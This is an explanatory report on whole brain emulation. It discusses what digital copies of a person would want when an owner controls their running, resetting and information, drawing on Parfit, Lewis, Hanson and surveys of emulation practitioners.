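# The motivation and preferences of digital copies of people whose lives are set by an owner

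## What a digital copy is and what its owner controls

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing the workings of a particular brain in software, closely enough that the software behaves as the person would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If someone does, whoever controls the computer will decide when the copy runs, what it hears about the world, what work it does and when it ends. The copy's wants under those conditions, and how they come to differ from the original person's, would depend a good deal on how the copy was made and what the controller can do to it.

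Ana, an invented example, is an accountant with two children. On a Friday afternoon a firm scans her brain, and from Monday it runs copies of her to audit accounts. Ana is the original, the person whose brain the firm scanned. Each running emulation of her is a copy. The firm is the owner because it controls the hardware, and it would be the owner in this sense even if a court had ruled that the copies belong to nobody.

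### From a brain to a running copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the target's internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model would write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

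Similarly, a chatbot trained on Ana's emails could complain convincingly about working late without containing any of the wants that made Ana complain. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 would not be a copy in this sense either, because it would not reproduce any one person. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), it is an AI model that the team intends to train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people.

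The three steps in making a copy are scanning the brain, modelling it and running the model. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the scan begins while the animal or person is alive, when instruments record the activity of neurons. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.

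To turn the diagram into a model, researchers write a rule for when each neuron fires, give each connection a strength, and adjust the numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. The connections also have to change with use so the copy can learn. A computer runs the model step by step through time, feeding it sights and sounds and turning its output into speech and movement. The copy needs a virtual or robotic body for this, and losing the old body also affects what it wants.

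A scan of this kind destroys the brain. Ana's case supposes a non-destructive scan, which nobody yet knows how to perform, so the original goes home to her children on Friday evening. The firm keeps a saved state, which is a stored record of her brain at one moment, and can start any number of copies from it. Copies that start from the same saved state are sibling copies. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that a copy begins with the original's memories, personality and values up to the moment of the scan, and that its own experiences shape it afterwards. Sibling copies are therefore identical at the start and begin to diverge once their experiences differ.

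### The owner's powers

An owner who controls the hardware has many powers over the digital copy unless someone takes them away. The law might forbid the owner to use some of them. Feygin and colleagues worry, for instance, about a volunteer who comes to regret the procedure and finds that ethical rules forbid anyone to switch the emulation off. Hanson (2016) describes many of these powers in *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of an economy that runs on emulated workers.

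- Starting, pausing and ending the copy. The firm starts a copy of Ana at nine on Monday, pauses it when the client's files turn out to be late, and ends it once the audit is done. The copy experiences no wait. As far as it can tell, the clock on the wall jumped. Hanson expects most copies to be temporary ones that end after a short task, many of them after about an hour.

- Setting its speed. Subjective time is time as the copy experiences it, and it parts from clock time whenever the copy runs faster or slower than a brain. Hanson considers speeds from a thousandth of the human rate to a thousand times it and beyond, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. At a thousand times, a copy gets through a forty-hour week in under two and a half minutes, and through a year in a little under nine hours. A copy started when Ana goes to bed on Friday could be a year older than she is by the time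 she gets up. At a thousandth, her children would grow up in about a week of its time.

- Duplicating it. The firm needs two hundred auditors in January, so it starts two hundred sibling copies. It can also spend a month teaching one copy the new tax rules, save that copy's state and start all two hundred from there, which makes training very cheap per head.

- Resetting it. A reset ends a running copy and starts again from a saved state, so that the copy loses everything it lived through in between. Suppose a copy discovers on Wednesday that the client is a crook, and refuses to sign. The firm resets it to Tuesday night and gives the file to somebody less fussy. The copy has lost what it learned about the client, while the firm keeps what it learned about the copy. Hanson thinks that storage would be cheap enough to save a state at least every five subjective minutes. Over an eight-hour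 day that makes 96 points to go back to.

- Choosing its surroundings, work and company. The copy may have an office with a view of a park or a grey room without a door. It may audit for six hours a day or sixteen, among old colleagues, among its own siblings, or alone.

- Deciding what it is told. Everything the copy sees and hears reaches it through the owner's machine. The firm can make the calendar on the office wall read Friday at every restart. It can hold back a message from Ana, or forge one. Hanson describes simulated settings that a copy cannot, while inside them, distinguish from reality, though in his forecast the copies have agreed to this beforehand.

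- Rewarding or hurting it. A clean audit might earn a free evening and a video call with the children. A sloppy one might bring pain without any injury, for as long as the owner likes. Hanson expects most copies to fear the theft of their minds, because it could lead to torture and slavery.

- Editing it. Here the owner alters the emulation itself and leaves its circumstances alone. The firm might try to damp whatever it is in the copy that misses the children. Whether it could do this with any precision is doubtful. Hanson assumes that brains will remain so poorly understood that only a limited set of tweaks is available, in which case early editing would probably resemble a drug with side effects more than the deletion of one want.

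Most of these powers have some counterpart in ordinary life. Employers set hours, jailers decide whom prisoners see, and governments censor the news. Duplicating and resetting have no real counterpart, and they also change how the other powers can be used. A manager who upsets a human employee can't undo it, but a firm that owns a copy can run it through the same Monday fifty times, change one sentence in the briefing each time, and keep the version that went best.

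### Motivation, preference and welfare

Whether a copy works well, whether it likes the work, and whether the arrangement is good for it are three questions with different answers. Suppose the firm's manager looks in on a copy of Ana late in its subjective evening and sees it going through the ledgers quickly and carefully. The manager makes two mistakes by concluding that the copy likes the work and that the arrangement is therefore good for it.

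Motivation is what the copy would try to do in a given situation. Preference is what it would choose if the alternatives were really open and carried no penalty. Welfare is what is good for the copy, whether or not it pursues or would choose it. The copy at its ledgers may be motivated to work hard on an audit because the manager promised a call home when it is finished, but given a free choice it might never open another ledger. If the firm did give it a free choice, with pay going to the children, it might prefer to take a double shift every night until it was worn out, even though that would be bad for it.

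Psychologists find a similar gap between values and wellbeing in ordinary people. Feygin and colleagues cite work by Sagiv and Schwartz in which people who value achievement, stimulation and self-direction tend to have a higher sense of wellbeing, while people with traditional values tend to have a lower one. These correlations don't show that the values cause the difference. But a person who cares about tradition presumably still chooses it.

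Motivation is what matters to the owner, because a motivated copy will audit the accounts. It is also easier to observe than preference or welfare, because the copy's behaviour reveals it, at least under the conditions the owner has set. Preference is much harder to determine, because the owner's powers keep the copy from being free, and a copy that understands its position has every reason to give the answer that the owner will reward. Judging welfare also requires a view of what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about whether that is pleasure, getting what one wants, or something else.

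Whether a copy is conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is right, according to Eric Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* (2022), a philosopher's assessment of emulation. On higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a suitable thought about that state. On global workspace theory, it is conscious when its content is available to many parts of the mind at once. A copy could well meet either condition. On a biological theory, consciousness requires the right kind of living tissue, so a copy of Ana might talk about her children just as she does without feeling anything.

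How much the copy's treatment matters depends heavily on whether it can suffer. If it can't, the owner's power to hurt it is little more than a power over its behaviour. Either way, the copy would try to do the same things. The rest of this report assumes only that a copy behaves as the person would, and uses "want" to mean whatever plays the same role in the copy that a want plays in Ana.

### How far emulation has come

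Complete maps of the connections between neurons, called connectomes, exist only for small animals such as roundworms and fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual connections measures about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole brain. People had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. But they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey. The mouse cortex that an American and Japanese team presented in November 2025 is more detailed, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections,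 according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The team built it from general databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any one mouse. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems joined an existing model of the fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive wrongly announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. A short script of the form "if dust, groom; if sugar, feed" would have produced much the same video. In September a large collaboration published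 the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, more than 166,000 neurons including the nerve cord, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports. Hobbyists soon had "fly brains" playing video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long its signal takes, or the electrical properties of the cells.

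Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal change. It adds that hunger, satiety, arousal and mating state all alter how a real fly responds to the same stimulus. The model therefore leaves out most of what makes a fly go after food at one moment and ignore it at the next, even though the fly's brain is the best mapped of any animal that walks and courts.

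Better data might close the gap, but Mandelbaum has a doubt that data alone would not remove. The hope that a wiring diagram will reproduce a mind rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, no matter what it is made of. He finds this reasonable for beliefs, because a state could hardly be a belief if perception never caused it, it never combined with motivation to produce action, and it never served as a premise. He considers the view much more tenuous for motivational states and for experiences such as seeing green. If he is right, software with Ana's wiring might keep her knowledge of tax law but have something badly wrong with its motivation.

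An emulation should probably include the brain's chemistry as well as its wiring, but it is not obvious how much detail is enough. If it must include single molecules, Mandelbaum argues, emulation is not feasible in the short term, by which he means even as late as 2064. This is a serious reason to doubt that copies will ever exist. It is a weaker objection to claims about what copies would want, since software without Ana's motivation would not behave as she does and so would not be an emulation of her.

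All evidence about human copies is therefore indirect. We can learn little from a fly model without hunger about an accountant who misses her children. Claims about Ana's copies rest on philosophical argument, economics, evolutionary theory, and studies and histories of people who had one body, one life and no saved state.

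## Which wants change the moment a copy starts

Ana lies down for the scan on Friday afternoon expecting to be home by seven and to put her children to bed. When the firm starts a copy of her on Monday, the copy expects this too, because it has had no new experiences and nobody has edited it. But many of Ana's wants are about whoever has them. The copy's wish to go home is therefore about the copy, which isn't going home.

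### "I", "here" and "now"

John Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no other way of referring to himself explains why he stopped. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have sent him to his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". "Now" works the same way. A professor who has believed all morning that the department meeting starts at noon sits still until he believes that it starts now.

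Perry solves this by separating the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and they will all look in their carts, but each believes something about a different person. People normally change state as circumstances change, which lets them keep believing the same fact. Someone who thinks "the meeting will begin" later thinks "the meeting has begun". A person who doesn't notice the change stays in the old state. Rip Van Winkle wakes up in the same state he fell asleep in twenty years earlier, so he believes he is a young man.

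On Monday morning, the copy starts in exactly the state Ana was in on the scanner bed. Like Rip Van Winkle, it doesn't know that time has passed, and it is ready to say, "It's Friday, and I'll be home by seven." Ana was right to believe this, but the copy is wrong about the day, the place and the evening's plans.

Perry writes about belief, and Lewis (1979) extends the point to wants in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. He proposes that what someone wants is always a property, something they would like to be true of themselves. He treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it holds, and a property as the set of possible individuals who have it. Every proposition has a matching property. For example, to want malaria cured is to want to live in a world where someone has cured it, and if one inhabitant of a world has that property, they all do. But no set of worlds matches the property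 of being at home with the children tonight, because Ana has it and her copy, in the same world, lacks it. So no description of how the world should be can fully express the want to be at home with them.

Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which one he is. Both are delighted with the world as it is, and neither much cares which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god who throws manna, he would have a new want, but it would not be a want for any further fact about the world.

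Two hundred sibling copies of Ana could be in much the same position. If the firm let only one of them call home, they could all agree about whether this was a good arrangement, and each would still want to be the one who calls. The firm could also give them all the full schedule, on which copy 117 ends at five o'clock. A copy that read it would not know whether to worry unless it could tell which copy it was, and the firm controls whether it can.

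If Perry's account of beliefs is extended to wants, Ana and the copy are in the same state but want different things. Ana wants Ana to put the children to bed, and the copy wants the copy to do it. On Lewis's account, they want the same thing, but only one of them can have it. Some philosophers have since denied that "I" needs special treatment. Whoever is right, what would satisfy Ana tonight would not satisfy the copy.

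### Sorting Ana's wants

| Kind of want | Examples from Ana | What becomes of it in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | that someone cure a disease; that the world have less misery in it | It carries over unchanged, and anyone's efforts can satisfy it |
| Self-referring | to keep my job; to put my children to bed tonight | It now concerns the copy, which can no longer satisfy it |
| Tied to a body | hunger, sleep, sex, a back that doesn't ache | It depends on what the emulation and its virtual body reproduce |

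Most everyday wants are mixtures. Wanting to put the children to bed includes wanting them to be fed, washed and unafraid, and Ana sees to that on Monday evening whether or not the copy hears about it. It also includes wanting to be the one who reads the story. The concern for the children's safety is about two particular people but not about the person who has it, so it carries over to the copy much as the wish for a cure does. An owner can therefore appeal to that concern by offering to pay into the children's savings account, while the offer of a promotion at Ana's old office wouldn't appeal to any want that survived the copying.

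Learning that it is a copy does not remove the self-referring part of a copy's wants. It will stop looking for its car keys, because it no longer believes it can drive home, but it may go on wanting to be at home, as a widow may go on wanting to see her husband. Even if nobody mistreats it, a copy starts with frustrated wants carried over from the scan.

Some of Ana's wants also depend on when "now" is. If the firm starts another copy from the same saved state in fifteen years, that copy will want to read a bedtime story to two children who have since grown up. Lewis gives an example from his own life. He looks forward to the evening when he will have finished the year's graduate admissions and can sit by the fire, glad that the work is over. He knew the date all along, so his pleasure comes from the work being behind him, not from learning a new fact about the world. A copy that the firm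 resets before the end of every audit could know to the minute when the audit finishes, but it would never experience the audit being over.

### Hunger, sleep and the virtual body

Bodily wants are also about the person who has them, but unlike the wish to go home, they can be missing from a copy altogether. Zanichelli and colleagues write that for an emulation to work in a body, it must receive chemical signals as well as light and sound. These signals, such as hormones and neuropeptides, carry information about the body's state to the brain. Researchers can so far track few of them at scale, and most brain models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical adjustment of how neurons respond.

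A scan detailed enough to preserve Ana's memories might not preserve her appetites. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer to one question, 17 agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of connections between neurons and their strengths, with molecular details secondary. They may well be right about memory, but the question did not cover appetite. A copy made to that standard might remember wanting dinner but be unable to feel hungry.

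Whether a copy gets hungry depends on which parts the makers include. If the emulation contains the brain's machinery for hunger, and the virtual body sends the signals of an emptying stomach, the copy gets hungry and the owner decides when it eats. With the machinery but without the signals, the copy might never be hungry, or it might stay as hungry as Ana was at the moment of the scan. If she skipped lunch that Friday, two hundred auditors could start work hungry every morning. If the machinery itself is missing, the copy may lose more than its appetite, since some of the chemicals involved in appetite, such as dopamine, also affect motivation generally.

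The need for sleep is harder to remove than the need for food. Insofar as it arises within the brain, a faithful emulation will get tired, and its owner can't fix that by giving it a better body. Sexual desire may survive as a general appetite, but if Ana wants her husband in particular, the copy has the same problem with him as it has with the children. Physical comfort is the only one of these wants that the copy could satisfy better than Ana can, since her back hurts and a virtual body doesn't have to include back pain.

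The owner has reasons both to remove a copy's hunger and to keep it. A copy that never gets hungry is easier to look after, but nobody can reward it with food.

### Would the copy let the firm end it?

On Tuesday evening the copy finishes the audit, and the manager tells it that the firm is about to end the copy. He adds that Ana is well and is putting the children to bed. How much this comforts the copy depends partly on how it sees its relationship to Ana.

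In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell, and a second machine on Mars that builds an exact replica out of new matter. In what he calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days while his replica lives on. The replica promises him that it will look after his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit thinks the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though it is natural to think it almost as bad as ordinary death.

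Parfit thinks we should care about a relation he calls R, which Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, describes as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity, with any cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. Usually whoever has relation R to Ana is Ana, but copying can change that. If two copies are made of her, she can't be the same person as both, because then the copies would be the same person as each other, and they aren't, since one can be in pain while the other is fine. Yet both copies have relation R to her. Parfit concludes from cases like this that "identity is not what matters", in a passage quoted by Kent (2019) in *Replication Ethics*.

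A copy that Parfit had convinced would probably accept its ending on Tuesday, since Ana shares all its memories and plans except those from its two days with the ledgers. A copy that had run for five years would have much less reason to, because Ana would share much less of what it remembered and cared about. A sibling might be a better successor than Ana, since one that the firm started from the copy's own state at noon on Tuesday would be missing only an afternoon of the copy's memories.

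The most serious objection is that nothing the copy learns or decides will ever reach Ana. Relation R connects Ana on Friday with both the copy on Tuesday and Ana on Wednesday, but nothing passes from the copy to her. Parfit's traveller is in the same position, since he lives for some days after the scan, and Parfit still keeps his view. Someone who loses the memory of a weekend to a blow on the head doesn't usually conclude that somebody died on Sunday night, so the view is plausible for a copy that runs for two days. It is much harder to believe for one that runs for five years.

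Parfit's view might also change what the copy wants for itself. *A Response* (Parfit, 1987) distinguishes direct concern about one's future, such as the dread of pain, from derivative concern, such as wanting to stay active in order to protect one's family. Parfit thinks that accepting his view would leave derivative concern alone but might weaken direct concern. He would care about himself tomorrow only as much as about a replica, whose pain he would not fearfully anticipate. A copy persuaded by Parfit might look after Ana and its siblings as it looks after itself, but it might instead stop worrying about what the firm does to any of them, including itself.

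The simplest rival view is that the copy is a new person. On what Parfit calls the physical criterion, a person lasts only as long as enough of his brain does, so nobody could wake up as a copy. Usul takes this view of his own copy in the forum post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*. He doubts he would care about it and expects it to want his wife and feel entitled to his belongings.

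A copy that took this view would refuse, because being ended would mean its own death, and Ana's good health would not make that any better. It could refuse without being hostile to her. One person who replied to Usul regards copies as far closer kin than any actual relatives, but people who would die to save a twin do not normally offer to die because the twin is doing well.

Another reply gives the best case against the view. In its scenario, aliens have been destroying everyone's brain and body each night and leaving a reasonably accurate copy in the bed. They offer to stop for a month, after which the person will die for good. Usul admits that horror would very likely drive him to take the deal by four in the morning. Most people would presumably refuse, and anyone who refuses is treating tomorrow's copy as himself. Ana's copy would also have to accept that it has never held the children,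 although it remembers doing so.

Other philosophers hold that several later people can each have a full claim to the same earlier life. As Parfit reports it, Lewis describes a division as two people who share their early stages and then separate, much as two roads may share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. On this account, at least two people were on the scanner bed, and Ana and the copy are each right to say "I raised the children."

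A copy with this view might accept or refuse its ending, depending on what it thinks a branch is. Some supporters of emulation, according to McKenzie and colleagues, believe that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person and that ending it is a death. A copy that agreed with them would refuse. Others, including Kenneth Hayworth, who wrote an influential proposal for emulating preserved brains, locate identity mainly in memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible as long as the memories persist. A copy that agreed with Hayworth might accept deletion, but it would be overlooking that Ana has only the memories up to Friday and that nobody else has the copy's memories from Monday and Tuesday. The firm could keep a saved state, but this would reassure the copy only if it found being in storage comforting.

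A further problem for Lewis's version is that the shared stage before the fork already has relation R to both later lives, though each of the two people will live only one of them. It seems odd to tell the copy that, if it ends on Tuesday, one of the two people who lay down on Friday will be dead and the other will have everything either of them could have hoped for.

Being nearly identical might affect what a copy wants for its siblings. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical emulations of one person are worth less than a billion different people. He argues that if this is true of identical lives, it must be very nearly true of lives that differ only by a slightly wrong shade of red now and then. A copy that shared the intuition might not mind much if the firm ended one of two siblings in their first minute. But Kent's emulations are identical by stipulation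 and sealed off from the world, while two copies working as auditors for different clients would probably stop being interchangeable within a few hours.

### How many people hold these views

Philosophers are divided on the simpler question of whether a teletransporter kills its passengers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 40.1% said it is death and 35.2% said it is survival, according to McKenzie and colleagues. Another 10.1% were agnostic or undecided, 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter, and the rest held other views. Parfit's teletransporter makes a new body of flesh and blood, so a philosopher could think its passengers survive without thinking that a person could survive as software.

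McKenzie and colleagues asked their practitioners about "whole brain emulation as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done optimally. Those with no interest in biostasis were told to answer as a particular person who had signed up for it might. Of the 22 respondents, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards expecting that emulation would be revival and allow continuity of experience, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival, and one was unsure. In an earlier survey of cryonicists, people who favour freezing the dead for later revival, about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

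These groups are small and unusual. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people, fewer than half of whom replied, and they warn that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than scientists at large. The respondents also answered a different question from the one Ana's copy faces. They were considering emulation as a way back from death, with no original alive at the same time, and asking whether some future emulation would be them. The copy looks back at a life it remembers as its own, and it may find the answer much more obvious.

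### Beliefs from before the scan

It would be convenient if the firm could ask Ana for her views on Friday and rely on them on Tuesday. One of the practitioners thought something like this must work, because a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would by definition stay enthusiastic, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be uneasy unless the sceptic had made peace with the idea beforehand.

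This is right about the copy's first few moments, and about opinions that don't involve "I". But suppose Ana tells the firm it may end her copies whenever it likes, because she will be safe at home. The copy remembers saying so, and may still agree that copies in general don't matter. However, Ana was calm because she thought "I will be safe at home", and that thought is false for the copy. Similarly, Usul's copy would wake up with his conviction that the other one doesn't matter, but the conviction would now be about Usul.

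People also may not expect what a theory they accept implies. One of the people who replied to Usul leans towards the view that sharing memories is all it takes to be the same person over time, so that after an upload he would have two equally good futures. He admits that if he lay down on an upload couch, he would still fully expect to get up from it. The copy, with exactly his memories, would then be rather surprised to find himself in a simulation.

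Even a belief that carries over intact may do little to help the copy when it needs it. Parfit's traveller had recently tried to console a dying friend with the same thoughts that his replica now offers him, and he finds that they help little. Parfit himself wrote that when he forgot the arguments for his view, his belief in some deeper fact about survival came back, and that reviewing them stunned his concern for his own future only "for a while". An accountant who ticked a box on Friday afternoon will probably not do better. This is one reason to doubt that consent before copying settles what a copy will put up with afterwards.

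## Agreement, bargaining and deception as ways to a copy's cooperation

The firm can still ask Ana on Friday to agree to the terms on which her copies will work. Once each copy is running, the firm can also bargain with it, lie to it, or threaten it. Nobody has tried any of this on a copy, so philosophers and science fiction writers have had to invent cases. An invented case can show which motive an offer or a lie depends on, but not how many people would have that motive.

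### Agreeing before the copy exists

Hanson thinks prior agreement would do much to secure a copy's cooperation. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he responds to Carl Shulman's suggestion that related copies would share values so closely that each would sacrifice itself for the group. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. He argues that copies have an advantage over other parties to a contract because they can accept the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. A copy would agree to start with certain resources, and to end when it could no longer pay to keep running. He expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devoted copies with shared values.

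This could go wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that copying is worth +10 to Ana, who gets a fee, and −6 to the copy, which has to do the ledger work. For Ana, zero is the value of not being copied, and for the copy it is the value of ending at once without pain.

| Who decides | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on Friday, counting both lives equally | 10 − 6 | +4 | Accept |
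| Ana on Friday, expecting to wake as either with equal chance | (½ × 10) − (½ × 6) | +2 | Accept |
| The copy on Monday, caring only about itself | −6 | −6 | Withdraw |

The two Anas who accept will always agree about a deal for a single copy, because the second result is always half the first. The copy has the same values as they do. It has only learned that it is the copy, and Ana could have predicted on Friday that one of the two people would learn this and regret signing.

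More copies make the problem worse. If the firm pays Ana +10 for each of two hundred copies, she gains 2,000 and each copy loses 6. Someone who expects to be equally likely to wake as any of the 201 now values the deal at almost +4, about twice as much as before. Yet 200 of the 201 people who remember agreeing to it will wish they hadn't.

Sharing the proceeds is the most direct remedy. If a unit is worth the same to both of them, Ana can pay the copy anything between 6 and 10 and both will be better off. At 8, each ends up with +2. But the copy has to be able to use the payment, and a copy that the firm will end on Tuesday has little use for a salary. It could take free evenings before then, or have the money go to the children, whom it cares about even if it won't see them spend it.

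The copy might also stay for Ana's sake. If it gives her gain at least 60% of the weight it gives its own loss, the deal is acceptable to it again, because her gain of 10 then offsets its loss of 6 (0.6 × 10 = 6). This only works while Ana's gain depends on the audit. If the firm paid her in full on Friday, the copy's work on Monday does nothing for her, even if the copy loves her as itself. The firm could preserve this motive by paying Ana by the day and making sure the copy knows.

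A firm would learn an unusual amount about a copy from how its siblings behave, because they all started from the same state. If one copy walks out on its second day, the firm learns something about the other 199. A copy might therefore keep working so that firms go on hiring its siblings. But being hired does not benefit the siblings if each leads a life worth −6, so reputation can help sustain a deal only if the copies gain something from it.

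The firm could instead look for people who keep their word at their own expense, which is the selection Hanson has in mind. A copy of such a person would finish the audit, but the deal would still leave it 6 worse off.

A lot depends on who agrees. A copy that has spent a year auditing knows what kind of life it is accepting for the new copy when it agrees to let the firm duplicate it. When Ana agrees on Friday, she has never been a copy, and she is certain to be the one who goes home with the money.

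### Whether Ana's promise binds the copy

Parfit describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard her husband as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask her to consent. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that she made her promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it.

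The firm would like to be in the wife's position, keeping a promise to someone who foresaw his own change of heart. But the wife stands to lose an estate by keeping her promise, while the firm benefits by getting its accounts audited. The Russian also bound himself because he expected to lose his ideals, whereas the copy has exactly Ana's values on Monday morning and objects because it is the one doing the work. If an earlier self may overrule a later one only when the later one has become corrupt, Ana has no authority over her copy.

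Appealing to personal identity doesn't help the firm much either. If the copy is a new person, it never promised anything, and Ana signed away somebody else's time. If the copy is Ana, it did promise, but people can normally resign from a job they have accepted.

Ordinary people tend to side with the later self, even in a case where that self is much less able to decide. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans to consider themselves, a best friend or a stranger. At first, this person has a preference about treatment for a fatal but probably curable illness, should it strike after they have lost much of their mind. Participants then watched a thirty-second time-lapse film of nature, which represented the passing of many years. After the film, the same person is in their seventies, has Alzheimer's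 disease, falls ill and now wants the opposite. The patient is emphatic about this in some versions and merely consistent in others. All participants decided whether the patient should get the treatment.

| Whose treatment | Followed a later wish for treatment | Followed a later wish for no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's | 78% | 64% |
| A best friend's | 77% | 63% |
| The participant's own | 59% | 54% |

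Most participants followed the later preference in every case, but they were noticeably more inclined to hold themselves than a stranger to what had been said first. Only about half thought they would still be their "true self" after the decline, while 75% thought so of a stranger who had become happy and wanted treatment. In most conditions, participants who thought the true self had survived were more likely to do what the patient now wanted.

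Ana may therefore misjudge how binding her consent will look to other people. On Friday she is deciding for her own future, and may feel strongly that she should keep to what she signs. Outsiders, such as a court or a newspaper, would probably have more sympathy with the copy's second thoughts. That sympathy should be stronger than in the study, because the patient there could no longer think clearly about medical decisions, while the copy can think as well as Ana ever could.

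The comparison also fails in a way that favours the firm. The patient's earlier self is no longer there to complain, while Ana is alive, may have spent the fee, and can still insist that she wants the deal kept. The study also has no answers from anyone in the later self's position, which is the copy's position here. Participants who decided for themselves were healthy people looking ahead to their own decline, much like Ana on Friday.

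### Bargaining with a running copy

If Ana's consent doesn't settle the matter, the firm could negotiate with the copy itself. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, written in 2015 by the pseudonymous DataPacRat, describes a fictional contract that shows what one copy might ask for. In the story, LoadBear dies and goes into cryonic storage in 2028, and a society of enthusiasts scans his brain in 2037. By 2040 his running copies are offering his saved state to anyone who will keep to their terms.

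LoadBear wants at least one copy of himself to survive indefinitely, and he thinks this is most likely if a great many strangers store him and run him. The survival of any copy will satisfy this want, so copying doesn't frustrate it as it frustrates Ana's wish to go home. A copy of LoadBear can work towards it even if he expects somebody to delete him soon. He therefore starts bargaining with much the same wants as the owner, and most of his terms concern ways an owner might undermine this shared interest.

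Under the first terms, a new LoadBear owes his owner for the processing power he uses, but the debt has to be reasonable, and he must have a fair chance of paying it off or else go free. The terms also forbid torture. LoadBear explains that people who work only to avoid punishment do just enough to avoid it, while people who keep some of the proceeds have a reason to do the work well. An owner who gets tired of a copy should pause him and store his current state, or pass it to someone who will, and should at least stop charging interest until he is running again.

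Other terms protect LoadBear's ability to bargain. The owner may not edit him without his permission, unless a recognised third party confirms that the edit is necessary. Returning him to an earlier saved state also requires his prior consent, because he considers it much the same as deleting the running copy. The owner also may not get him drunk and hold him to what he agrees to. LoadBear does not mind most edits and expects to accept them, but his agreement would be worthless if an owner could alter him until he said yes, or restart him until he happened to say yes.

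LoadBear has no objection to running slowly. Without edits, he works about 42 hours a week, a quarter of his time, and sleeps 40% of the time. With a program that compresses sleep and some other recommended edits, he can work more than half the time. He is also unusually easy to keep content. Ana would ask for her children, whom the firm can't provide, but LoadBear in life preferred his own company so strongly that he met the criteria for schizoid personality disorder. He recommends himself for jobs whose isolation would drive more sociable copies insane.

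The contract depends most on outside contact. The owner must give LoadBear uncensored access to at least one of seven bodies, including the Government of Canada and LoadBearNet Alpha, a network of his own copies. He can then check that the owner is keeping to the terms, and other people can find out that LoadBear keeps his word. If the owner cuts him off, LoadBear will consider himself a free man and try to move to another server.

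LoadBear's line to the Government of Canada runs through the owner's computer, so the owner could impersonate a civil servant, practising on new copies until one was convinced. LoadBear might test the official with a question that only a real contact could answer, but the owner can get anything a new copy knows from another new copy. If the owner cut the line, LoadBear would also lose his escape and could only refuse to work, which is all that Ana's copy can do without a contract.

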